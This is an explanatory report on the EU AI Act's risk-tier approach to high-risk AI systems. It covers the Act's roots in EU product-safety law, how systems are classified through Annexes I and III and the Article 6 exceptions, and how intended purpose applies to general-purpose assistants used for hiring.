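# Risk-tier regulation of high-risk AI systems and the principles it borrows from other safety regimes

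## What risk-tier regulation is and where it comes from

Risk-tier regulation is a type of safety law that sorts products or activities into classes by how much harm they could do, with heavy duties for the higher-risk classes and light duties or none for the lower ones. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, takes this approach. It bans a short list of practices, places most of its duties on a class of "high-risk" systems and leaves most other AI software alone. Few of its tools are new; conformity assessment, CE marking and notified bodies all come from EU laws on goods such as machines, lifts and toys.

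### Hazard, harm and risk

A tool that ranks job applicants illustrates the basic terms. A software company trains the tool on ten years of CVs and hiring decisions. An employer with several thousand applications for a few dozen posts uploads the CVs, the tool ranks them by score, and a recruiter reads the top fifty. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the tool falls in the class subject to most of the Act's duties.

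Suppose the employers in the training data seldom hired people with long gaps in their CVs, and the tool has learned to mark such gaps down. That learned pattern is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The harm occurs only when someone with a gap applies and is affected, as when the tool ranks a qualified woman who spent two years nursing a parent nine-hundredth and she never gets an interview. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. The AI Act defines risk the same way in the amended text reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 9 uses the word "hazard" without defining it, and the engineers' meaning is the natural one to give it.

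The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them:

expected harm = people exposed × probability of harm to each × severity of that harm

As an invented example, suppose 40,000 people a year pass through the ranking tool and it wrongly denies 1 in 200 of them an interview, which is 200 people. A recruiter who errs at the same rate but reads only 400 CVs wrongly denies two people an interview. Software that recommends films may misjudge one viewer in three, but each mistake wastes an evening at most, so the total harm stays small. In hiring, the total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. It is the same whether the 200 lost interviews are scattered at random or nearly all fall on women, although discrimination law treats those two outcomes very differently.

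### Why regulators sort by tier

Every safety check takes engineers' time, documents, tests and perhaps an outside assessor. If the law required the full set for every piece of software, the makers of spam filters would spend far more than the prevented harm was worth, and inspectors would have to cover an enormous number of harmless products. Regulatory effort should therefore be proportionate to expected harm. For this reason, *Recital 26* in the Act's preamble, as published by the European Commission, calls for rules that match "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can generate. *Risk levels*, published by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists email spam filters, product suggestions and computer games among the vast majority of applications that present no particular risk.

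Applied strictly, the principle would require duties that rise smoothly with each system's measured risk. Such a law would be unworkable because nobody knows the probability of harm before release, and measuring it for every product would cost as much as the checks themselves. Lawmakers instead rely on what they can observe in advance, mainly the system's purpose. Every applicant-ranking tool therefore goes into the same class, regardless of how careful its makers were or how many people apply. This helps firms considerably, since they can know their duties before they write any code. However, some safe tools will carry heavy duties, and some dangerous ones will escape them because no list mentions those tools.

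However, duties are worth imposing only where they can reduce the harm. Some uses may be so risky that no amount of testing and paperwork makes them tolerable, and these are usually banned. Within the high-risk class, Article 9(3) of the Act sets a similar limit by confining the provider's risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information.

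### From technical directives to the New Approach

The Act's method for imposing these duties is about forty years old. In the 1960s and 1970s the European Community tried to open its internal market by agreeing detailed technical rules for each product, a method lawyers now call the Old Approach. Each directive under Article 100 of the EEC Treaty needed the consent of every national government, and industry could change a design faster than ministers could agree on rules for the previous one. The Court of Justice eased the problem in 1979 by ruling that a member state must in general admit a product lawfully sold in another, though a state could still refuse on safety grounds. In March 1985 the British trade minister Paul Channon told Parliament that technical harmonisation had been "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

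National ministers changed course two months later. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) set out four principles:

- Legislation contains only the "essential requirements" that a product must meet, above all for safety.
- Standards organisations write the technical specifications that satisfy those requirements.
- The specifications stay voluntary.
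- National authorities must presume that a product made to the standards meets the essential requirements, while a manufacturer who takes another route has to prove it.

The ministers hoped to halt the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product". They insisted that the essential requirements be precise enough to create enforceable obligations and to let a certification body apply them even where no standard existed. Governments remained responsible for safety. Under a safeguard clause, a state that found a product dangerous had to act against it, whatever certificates it carried. If the product was certified, the state then had to tell the Commission whether the manufacturer had ignored the requirements or misapplied a standard, or whether the standard itself was at fault.

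Over the next two decades the directives diverged in their definitions, and the quality of the bodies that certified products varied from country to country. In 2008 the EU replaced these inconsistent rules with the New Legislative Framework. One regulation set common rules for accrediting assessment bodies and for market surveillance. A companion decision supplied model clauses for lawmakers to copy into each new product law, including shared definitions, duties for everyone in the supply chain and a set of assessment procedures to choose from. Goods that now carry the CE mark include machinery, gas appliances, medical equipment, toys, pressure equipment and drones, according to the accountancy body ICAEW (2022).

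### The chain from law to inspection

A woodworking saw illustrates the sequence. The law sets an essential requirement, for instance that guards must keep the user's hands away from moving parts. A European standards body, usually CEN or its electrical counterpart CENELEC, writes the detail, such as how wide an opening in the guard may be and how to test it. The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment, testing the saw and assembling documents to show that it meets the legal requirements. For some products, an independent organisation must take part. If the saw passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration and fixes the CE mark to it. Inspectors later carry out market surveillance, in which they test saws already on sale and can order the manufacturer to correct or withdraw them.

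The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though people often read it as an official seal of approval. Officials usually do not check the product before it is sold. The 1985 Resolution made this the general rule by barring member states from setting up their own controls before sale, except where a directive for a special sector provided for them. Member states had to rely on spot checks afterwards.

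The same chain applies to the applicant-ranking tool. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data that are "sufficiently representative". A standard should tell the provider how to measure that and how much is enough. The provider assesses the tool, declares that it conforms, applies the CE mark (in digital form, for software) and puts it on sale, and an authority may examine it later. An engineer can measure the gap in a saw's guard, but how well a set of CVs represents future applicants depends on which applicants and which job.

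### The four levels of the AI Act

The top tier consists of prohibited practices. The European Commission counts nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider of the ranking tool could fall into this tier by accident, for example by adding a module that scores applicants' emotions from video interviews.

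The next level is high-risk systems, which are classified as such either through a product-safety law listed in Annex I, as with AI in a medical device, or through a sensitive use listed in Annex III, as with hiring. Below them are systems with transparency duties under Article 50, which mostly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or to mark synthetic content. Everything else falls into the unregulated level. That name is slightly too strong, because Article 4 requires every provider and deployer of AI to support their staff's understanding of it, and data protection and discrimination law still apply.

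A single system can be subject to duties from more than one level of the Commission's risk pyramid. For example, a tool that interviews candidates through a chatbot and ranks them is subject to the high-risk duties and must also make clear to candidates that they are talking to software. General-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into many different systems, are not part of the pyramid. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and these models by their capabilities.

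For the high-risk class, Articles 9 to 15 set the substantive requirements:

- Article 9: run a risk management process throughout the system's life, and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
- Article 10: use training, validation and testing data that suit the purpose, and examine them for bias.
- Article 11: write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date.
- Article 12: build in automatic logging of events.
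- Article 13: give deployers clear instructions, including the system's accuracy and its limits.
- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and can override or stop it.
- Article 15: achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

In the hypothetical case above, the provider should discover under Article 10 that the tool ranks candidates lower for career gaps, because the article requires it to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. Under Article 13, the provider should then pass this information to the employer, including, "when appropriate", how the tool performs for specific groups. None of the seven articles sets a numerical threshold for performance. Article 15 does not state how accurate a ranking tool must be, just as an essential requirement for saws does not specify the width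 of a guard.

### Who has to do what

Most duties fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. In the example, the provider is the software company. The employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. A supermarket chain that builds a ranking tool for its own recruiters is both a provider and a deployer, even if it never sells the tool.

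A notified body is an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. One will probably never assess the ranking tool, because only biometric systems among the Annex III uses can require outside assessment, and providers of hiring tools assess their own products. The market surveillance authority is a public body, normally a national one, that checks systems already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. The 2026 amendments give this role to the Commission's AI Office, with some exceptions, when the same corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

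Austria's regulator RTR points out that the EU legislature largely modelled this set of actors on product law, including the Medical Devices Regulation, and that "affected persons" are not among them. The job applicant is an affected person. Unlike someone who buys a saw, who can choose another brand, return it or read the warning label, an applicant did not choose the ranking tool, does not receive its instructions, and depends on the provider, the employer and the authority to have done their work.

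### The amended timetable

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. Under the original Act they would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council postponed both dates, chiefly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. (The European Parliament briefing gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which the Official Journal contradicts.) The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has these main dates:

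| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibition on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring |
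| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |

Under the 1985 design, a certifier was supposed to be able to apply the essential requirements without any standard. The reason for the delay fits poorly with that design, because legislators evidently doubted that companies could apply Articles 9 to 15 without standards.

Systems already on the market get further relief. If the software company lawfully sells its first copy of the ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after 2 December without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company with a nearly finished product therefore has some reason to release it before 2 December and avoid significant design changes afterwards, though software rarely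 goes long without updates.

### The older regimes

Five older safety regimes offer tests of how well these tools work.

Machinery law was an early subject of the New Approach. The Digital Omnibus has taken machines out of the AI Act's direct scope by requiring the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical device law has its own risk classes and requires a notified body to assess most devices above the lowest class, and the AI Act applies alongside it. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. The AI Act affects aviation only indirectly, by instructing the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Nuclear regulators license each plant, and the operator must satisfy them that it is safe before the reactor runs. A medicine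 cannot go on sale until a regulator has judged the evidence from its trials.

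## How a system is classified as high-risk

Before releasing an AI system, a provider must use Article 6 of the AI Act to determine whether it is high-risk. A system can qualify through either the product laws in Annex I or the sensitive uses in Annex III. The Act defines AI systems in Article 3(1) as those that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and other software is excluded. A spreadsheet that adds two points for a degree and one for a driving licence would probably fall outside the Act, even if an employer ranked applicants with it.

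The fullest guide to the procedure is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidance had been expected by 2 February, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The consultation was open until 23 July, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the July amendments, although it anticipated several of them.

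### Products and their safety components

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third party to assess the product. The listed laws cover toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other goods. A software update or remote service that the provider sells separately can also qualify.

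Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. It has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, as with a camera system that stops a robot when someone walks into its cell. The European Commission illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. An AI system that tunes combustion to save energy has no safety function, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. A system that plans heating around a family's habits meets neither test, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

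The provider has a lot of control over the result of the safety-function test because it writes the statement of purpose, but it can change the result of the failure test only by building the product differently. The danger must be more than theoretical, but the draft sets no minimum probability.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended these rules because they thought the old definition could classify too many systems as high-risk. They wrote the purpose-based meaning of "safety function" into Article 3(14). A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

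The change is smaller than it looks, since the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in nearly the same way in its May draft. There may be one gap, because Article 3(14) still mentions danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An efficiency tool whose failure could ruin a warehouse's stock without endangering anyone might therefore not be classified as high-risk.

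Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it follows harmonised standards in full. In the European Commission's view, AI in such a product can still be high-risk, because the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not determine the class. The EU's 2025 regulation on toy safety takes the same position. The July amendments add that a third-party assessment does not count towards high-risk classification if it is required solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference that affects neither.

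### Where the duties come from

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only Article 6(1) and a few other provisions of the Act apply, and the substantive duties have to come through the sector's own law.

The July amendments took machinery out of the Act's direct scope by moving it from Section A to Section B. An AI system that stops a robot arm can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the duties that apply to it will come from the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council require the new rules under that regulation to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards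 written for the AI Act.

A new Article 2(13) deals with overlap between the AI Act and the laws left in Section A. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a sector's law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. The product stays high-risk, but its maker does less duplicate work. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection, which will be hard to judge where the two laws address different risks, such as injury to patients under a device rule and bias in data under the AI Act.

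### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III names eight areas, but a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses listed within them. The table gives one listed use from each area and a similar use that is not high-risk, either because no entry covers it or because an exception in Article 6(3) applies.

| Area | A listed use | A similar use outside the class |
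|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people in a crowd by their faces | Matching a traveller's face to their own passport |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity | Components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Education | Deciding who is admitted to a university | Sorting applications by the year group applied for |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Scheduling interviews |
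| Essential services | Pricing life or health insurance | Pricing car insurance |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that a person will reoffend | Money-laundering checks that an accounting firm runs to meet its own legal duties |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge research and apply the law | Planning the logistics of an election campaign |

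A provider cannot take a system off the high-risk list by having a person make the final decision. The European Commission explains that human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

### The exceptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission gives examples of each:

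- **Narrow procedural task.** A tool checks applicants' bar membership numbers against the official register and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed".
- **Improving finished human work.** A tool flags contradictions in a completed assessment without changing its conclusion.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A company audits its earlier hiring for inconsistencies, using anonymised records.
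- **Preparatory task.** A tool gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions without analysing the claimant's case.

In all of these cases, the system has no material influence on the decision about a person. A tool that scores or ranks its inputs, or merely labels documents "useful" and "less useful", does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than a preparatory task. Splitting a product into harmless-looking modules doesn't exempt it either, because the Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output influences the decision.

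A system that profiles people is always high-risk if it has a listed use, even when it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or finances. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, since it need not involve judging them or predicting anything about them. The rule can also apply when a hiring tool profiles people other than the applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions, which could fall under the exception for detecting patterns. However, the tool stays high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

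The provider itself decides whether an exception applies. It must record its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. In the July amendments, the European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement but stopped requiring providers to enter a short summary of why they consider the system not to be high-risk or a list of the countries where it is on the market. A job applicant or journalist who searches the database can therefore see which exception a provider claims but not why. Authorities can request the full assessment from the provider. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

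### Four systems put through the test

**Ranking applicants.** Annex III lists recruitment and selection, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. One of the European Commission's examples is almost identical to the ranking tool in this report. It compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces a list such as "top 5 candidates". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. No exception applies, because the tool evaluates candidates and also profiles them by judging from their CVs how well they would do a job. Another example in the draft, a background-check tool that alerts employers to unexplained employment gaps, is also high-risk because it profiles applicants.

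**Correcting spelling in CVs.** The draft has no example of this, so the classification has to be inferred from the most similar examples. A spelling checker that applicants run on their own CVs is outside Annex III, just as the European Commission excludes tools that help candidates tailor a CV to a vacancy. The employer doesn't control the tool, and the candidate uses it outside the selection process.

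If the employer's software instead corrects every incoming CV before a recruiter reads it, the software is part of recruitment and needs an exception. The exception for narrow procedural tasks fits best, because it covers changes to how data are presented. The exception for improving finished human work fits less well, because an improvement must not alter the legal or economic position of the people affected, and corrected spelling might help an applicant get an interview. The Commission exempts a tool that organises information from CVs into a searchable database. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, so the two exceptions may be difficult to tell apart in practice.

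The software would lose the exemption if it counted each applicant's errors and passed the number on as a sign of carelessness, because it would then be evaluating the applicant. It would also lose the exemption if the corrected text went straight into the ranking tool as part of a single system.

**Credit scoring.** Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. A tool that scores mortgage applicants is high-risk, and because it evaluates their finances, the profiling rule bars it from the exceptions. However, the European Commission applies the entry only to "essential" private services. These include ordinary loans, mortgages and credit-card limits, but not holiday loans, premium credit cards or margin trading. A model could therefore be high-risk when it scores mortgages but unregulated when it scores holiday loans, even if its error rate is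 the same. If the provider intends it for both uses, it is high-risk.

Tools for assessing companies fall outside the entry because it protects natural persons. Tools whose main purpose is detecting financial fraud are also excluded, even if a lender later uses their output in a credit assessment. A system that only sets prices is excluded too, unless the provider combines it with the credit assessment in one process. These distinctions have a large effect on lenders, but many of them come from the draft's interpretation rather than the wording of Annex III, so a court could interpret the entry differently.

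**Optimising a lift's energy use.** Lifts fall under Section A of Annex I, and EU lift law requires a notified body to take part in their assessment, so an AI system that optimises a lift's energy use is high-risk if it is a safety component. Its purpose is to save electricity, so it has no safety function, and the new Article 6(1a) excludes it if it does nothing else and its failure endangers nobody.

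If the optimiser decides only which of four lifts answers a call and when idle lifts go into standby, it is not high-risk, because a failure would only make people wait longer or the building use more power. If it also controls how hard the lift brakes or how quickly the doors close, a malfunction could injure a passenger, so it becomes a safety component under Article 6(1b). The European Commission also treats a system for door timing and obstacle detection as a safety component, even if its provider intends it only to make the lift more efficient. An engineer could keep the optimiser out of the class by having a conventional controller block any unsafe command, which is better than rewriting the instruction manual because it would also make the lift safer.

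### Medical devices are graded by severity

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has four classes, which rise in risk from I through IIa and IIb to III. Its Rule 11 classifies software by its use and how serious the consequences could be. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors vital signs is in IIb if changes in those signs could mean immediate danger. Most other medical software is in class I.

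Likelihood plays little part in this classification. Rule 11 puts a tool that could cause a fatal misdiagnosis in class III whether it errs once in a hundred scans or once in a million. The manufacturer deals with probability later, in its risk management and clinical evidence. So even this older, more finely graded system doesn't sort products by measured risk. It does separate fatal errors from minor ones, which Annex III does not do within a listed use.

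The AI Act inherits part of this grading through Annex I. Manufacturers generally assess class I software themselves, so AI software in that class isn't high-risk under Article 6(1). AI software in class IIa or above needs a notified body, so it is high-risk. The AI Act's own requirements in Articles 9 to 15 are the same for every class from IIa up. The Act doesn't grade hiring tools, so one that ranks twenty applicants for a summer job in a café is in the same category as one that screens every applicant to a national railway.

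### Whether a list of uses can stand in for risk

Legal scholars, including Martin Ebers and Claudio Novelli, have criticised the Act for relying on fixed categories that may not match the actual risk of a system. Vera Lúcia Raposo has raised the related worry of overregulation. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and it justifies heavy duties by high risk.
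2. Annex III sorts systems by use, without measuring how likely or how severe the harm from a particular system is.
3. Systems with the same use differ greatly in both respects, and some unlisted uses are more dangerous than some listed ones.
4. The high-risk class therefore includes harmless systems and leaves out harmful ones.

The second step is correct about individual systems. The European Commission states that a provider seeking an exemption gets no separate assessment of its system's risk beyond the four conditions. The step is less convincing about the list as a whole, because Article 7 requires the Commission, when it considers adding a use, to consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can avoid or reverse the outcome, and what harm such systems have already caused. The Commission thus assesses probability and severity once, for a typical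 system with that use, rather than for every product.

The third step is an empirical claim, and there is little evidence on how much real systems vary. The German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 business systems in 2023, but lawmakers had not yet settled the final text, so the results cannot show how many systems the present exceptions remove or what the 2026 amendments have changed. Still, it is easy to construct examples that support the claim. The café's ranking tool can do little damage, but it evaluates people, so the profiling rule keeps it in the high-risk class. Car insurance isn't listed, even though it can determine whether someone can commute to work.

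For harmless systems inside the class, the best defence of the list is the low cost of sorting. Suppose full compliance costs *C* per system, a proper measurement of its risk costs *M*, and a share *h* of the systems on the list is harmless. Suppose also that providers can reuse the measurement work if their system turns out to be dangerous. Measuring every system first would then save, on average:

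saving per system = *h* × (*C* − *M*)

With invented figures of €100,000 for compliance, €80,000 for measurement and 30% harmless systems, the average saving is €6,000 per system, or 6% of the compliance cost. Measurement costs nearly as much as compliance because both require much of the same work, such as collecting representative data, testing on different groups and recording the results. The saving would be much larger if a cheap test could reliably identify the harmless systems. The four exceptions are an attempt at such a test.

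A test based on measured risk would also give providers a reason to rate their own risk as low, and many borderline results would be disputed. With the list, a lawyer can usually classify a ranking tool in an afternoon. Classification is harder in borderline cases, such as the holiday loan and the spelling checker, where the list is unclear and the Commission's guidelines have to clarify it.

Classifying systems by a list saves effort, but the list can leave out dangerous systems. To address this, Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a full new law, following an annual review of the list. Parliament or the Council can block an addition within three months, or six if either extends the period. The new use must pose at least as much risk as those already listed and belong to one of the eight existing areas. The Commission could therefore propose adding car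 insurance, arguing that it is an essential private service. It could not add a companion chatbot that deepens a teenager's depression, because no area in Annex III covers one. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create a ninth area.

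## Intended purpose and general-purpose systems

Annex III sorts AI systems by intended purpose, which for most products the provider decides. Article 3(12) of the AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its draft guidelines, defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the setting and conditions of use. The evidence for it is the provider's instructions for use, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Engineers' unstated intentions don't count, and neither do uses that customers discover themselves.

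Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It doesn't require bad intent. Suppose the provider of the applicant-ranking tool designed its score to show how closely a CV matches a vacancy. A recruiter who reads the score as the probability that someone will do the job well is misusing the tool, and the provider could easily have foreseen this.

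### Why product law starts from the use

A ladder has one main use. People lean it against a wall, climb it and work from it, so the manufacturer can list most of the ways it could hurt someone: a rung breaks, the foot slides or the ladder tips sideways. The manufacturer can then test for each hazard, for example by loading a rung with several times the weight of a heavy user. It can also predict some misuse, such as standing on the top rung or leaning out too far, and respond with a wider base or a warning label. Nobody expects it to test the ladder for unrelated uses, such as breaking down a door.

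A pacemaker has an even narrower purpose. It stimulates the heart in patients with certain conditions, and the manufacturer knows before the first implant that it must test for battery failure, broken leads and interference from hospital scanners.

Safety engineers have built this starting point into their general method. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, trace it to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in standards, which has engineers state the intended use at the outset. They also explain that the method fits the most capable general-purpose systems badly because what such a system can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it. Methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

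### How much depends on one definition

Suppose the provider of the ranking tool describes its purpose as "ranking applicants for warehouse and shop jobs in Germany". That phrase puts the tool in the high-risk class, because Annex III lists recruitment. It also determines which hazards the provider must look for under Article 9 and which applicants the data must represent under Article 10. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the tool against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the purpose. If the provider had written "ranking applicants for any job", it would have to show that the tool also works for nurses and pilots.

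A narrow description of the intended purpose therefore reduces the provider's testing, but it leaves more work for customers who want to use the system for something else. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for providers, because it determines who has to reassess the system when its use changes.

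Foreseeable misuse has a much smaller role. Article 9(2) requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of such misuse, but misuse cannot make a system high-risk, because it is by definition outside the intended purpose. Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, so a company that sells ordinary office software has no duty under it to consider that employers might use the software to rank applicants, however likely that is. This matters little for a spreadsheet but more for a general assistant, which can do the whole job of the ranking tool.

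### A general assistant that ranks applicants

Suppose a supplier sells an assistant that drafts letters, summarises documents and writes code. A recruiter pastes in fifty CVs and asks for the ten best candidates for a warehouse job. The assistant returns a ranked list with a reason for each choice. It may mark down career gaps just as the specialised tool did, but nobody has tested it for hiring or told the recruiter how accurate it is.

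The European Commission's draft guidelines (paragraph 12) would determine the intended purpose of such products from everything the supplier publishes or agrees with customers, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If these materials offer the system for "a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting it or ruling out high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. The Commission would apply this above all where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

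A supplier cannot escape by putting an exclusion in its terms of service while its examples or general presentation promote the excluded use. It must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all its materials. Applied to four invented suppliers, paragraph 12 would probably give these results:

| How the supplier presents the assistant | Class |
|---|---|
| "For every task in every department", with no exclusions | High-risk |
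| The same slogan, a video in which a manager compares CVs, and a ban on hiring in the terms of service | High-risk |
| General office help, with hiring excluded everywhere but credit scoring never mentioned | High-risk, because of credit scoring |
| Help with writing and coding, with every Annex III use excluded in all materials | Not high-risk |

A specialised product isn't high-risk just because it could be put to a high-risk use. In a footnote on hiring, the European Commission gives the example of software that companies use to compare tender offers, which isn't high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person, a task resembling recruitment. The reason seems to be that the software's stated purpose doesn't include hiring, whereas "every task in every department" does.

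### When the employer becomes the provider

An employer can also take over the provider's duties. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, gives three ways in which a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which stays high-risk.
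- It changes the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that the system becomes high-risk. The Act expressly includes general-purpose systems here.

Only the change of purpose matters for the assistant, and whether it applies depends on how the supplier marketed the product. If the supplier marketed the assistant for all uses, it is high-risk from the start under paragraph 12. An employer that ranks applicants with it is using it as intended and remains a deployer, while the supplier has the provider's duties. If the supplier consistently excluded hiring, the assistant is not high-risk, and an employer that turns it into a hiring tool becomes the provider.

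DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, starts from the view that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose. This view is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. It matches the outcome under Article 25 only when the supplier has excluded the use. The firm later explains, though, that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed tools.

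The wording is also unclear when the supplier advertises the assistant for everything but never classifies it as high-risk. If "has not been classified" refers to what the supplier did, the employer could become the provider because of the supplier's mistake. If it refers to the correct legal class, the supplier remains responsible. The second reading is fairer, because a supplier shouldn't be able to pass on its duties by failing to perform them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

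It is also unclear how much an employer must do to change the purpose. CERRE, whose project on the Act had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among others, contrasts two companies. One builds a recruiting tool on a general assistant, using a fixed prompt to produce a shortlist from a job description and a batch of CVs. That company clearly becomes a provider, even though it made no technical change to the assistant. The other gives the assistant to all its staff. Its recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. CERRE considers this case unresolved and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers.

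The argument for a low threshold is that a ranking affects the applicant in the same way whether it comes from a purpose-built tool or a typed question. However, a recruiter who types one question hasn't obviously changed the product's purpose, because Article 3(12) defines that purpose by reference to the provider's documents. A sensible threshold would be met when the employer adopts the use as an organisation, for instance by giving its recruiters a standard ranking prompt or telling them to shortlist with the assistant.

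An employer that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on all of the provider's duties, from risk management to conformity assessment, even though it has never seen the model's training data. The original supplier is no longer the provider of that specific system but must help the employer comply. Since the July 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

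However, the supplier owes none of this help under Article 25(2) if it clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties but little chance of performing them. In effect, this bans an employer that reads the terms from ranking applicants with the assistant. If the employer doesn't read them, the applicant's protection depends on an authority discovering the use, and CERRE finds no clear duty in the Act for the employer to notify the supplier of the change. CERRE also notes that Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, has no matching exemption. A supplier that has excluded high-risk uses might therefore still owe some help.

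### Whether paragraph 12 gets the balance right

The first argument for paragraph 12 comes from the text of the Act, which includes promotional materials in its definition of intended purpose. A supplier whose advertisement shows a manager comparing CVs has therefore stated a purpose, regardless of what its legal documents say. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose slogan invites customers to use its assistant for everything is inviting them to use it for hiring, and it earns money from those who do.

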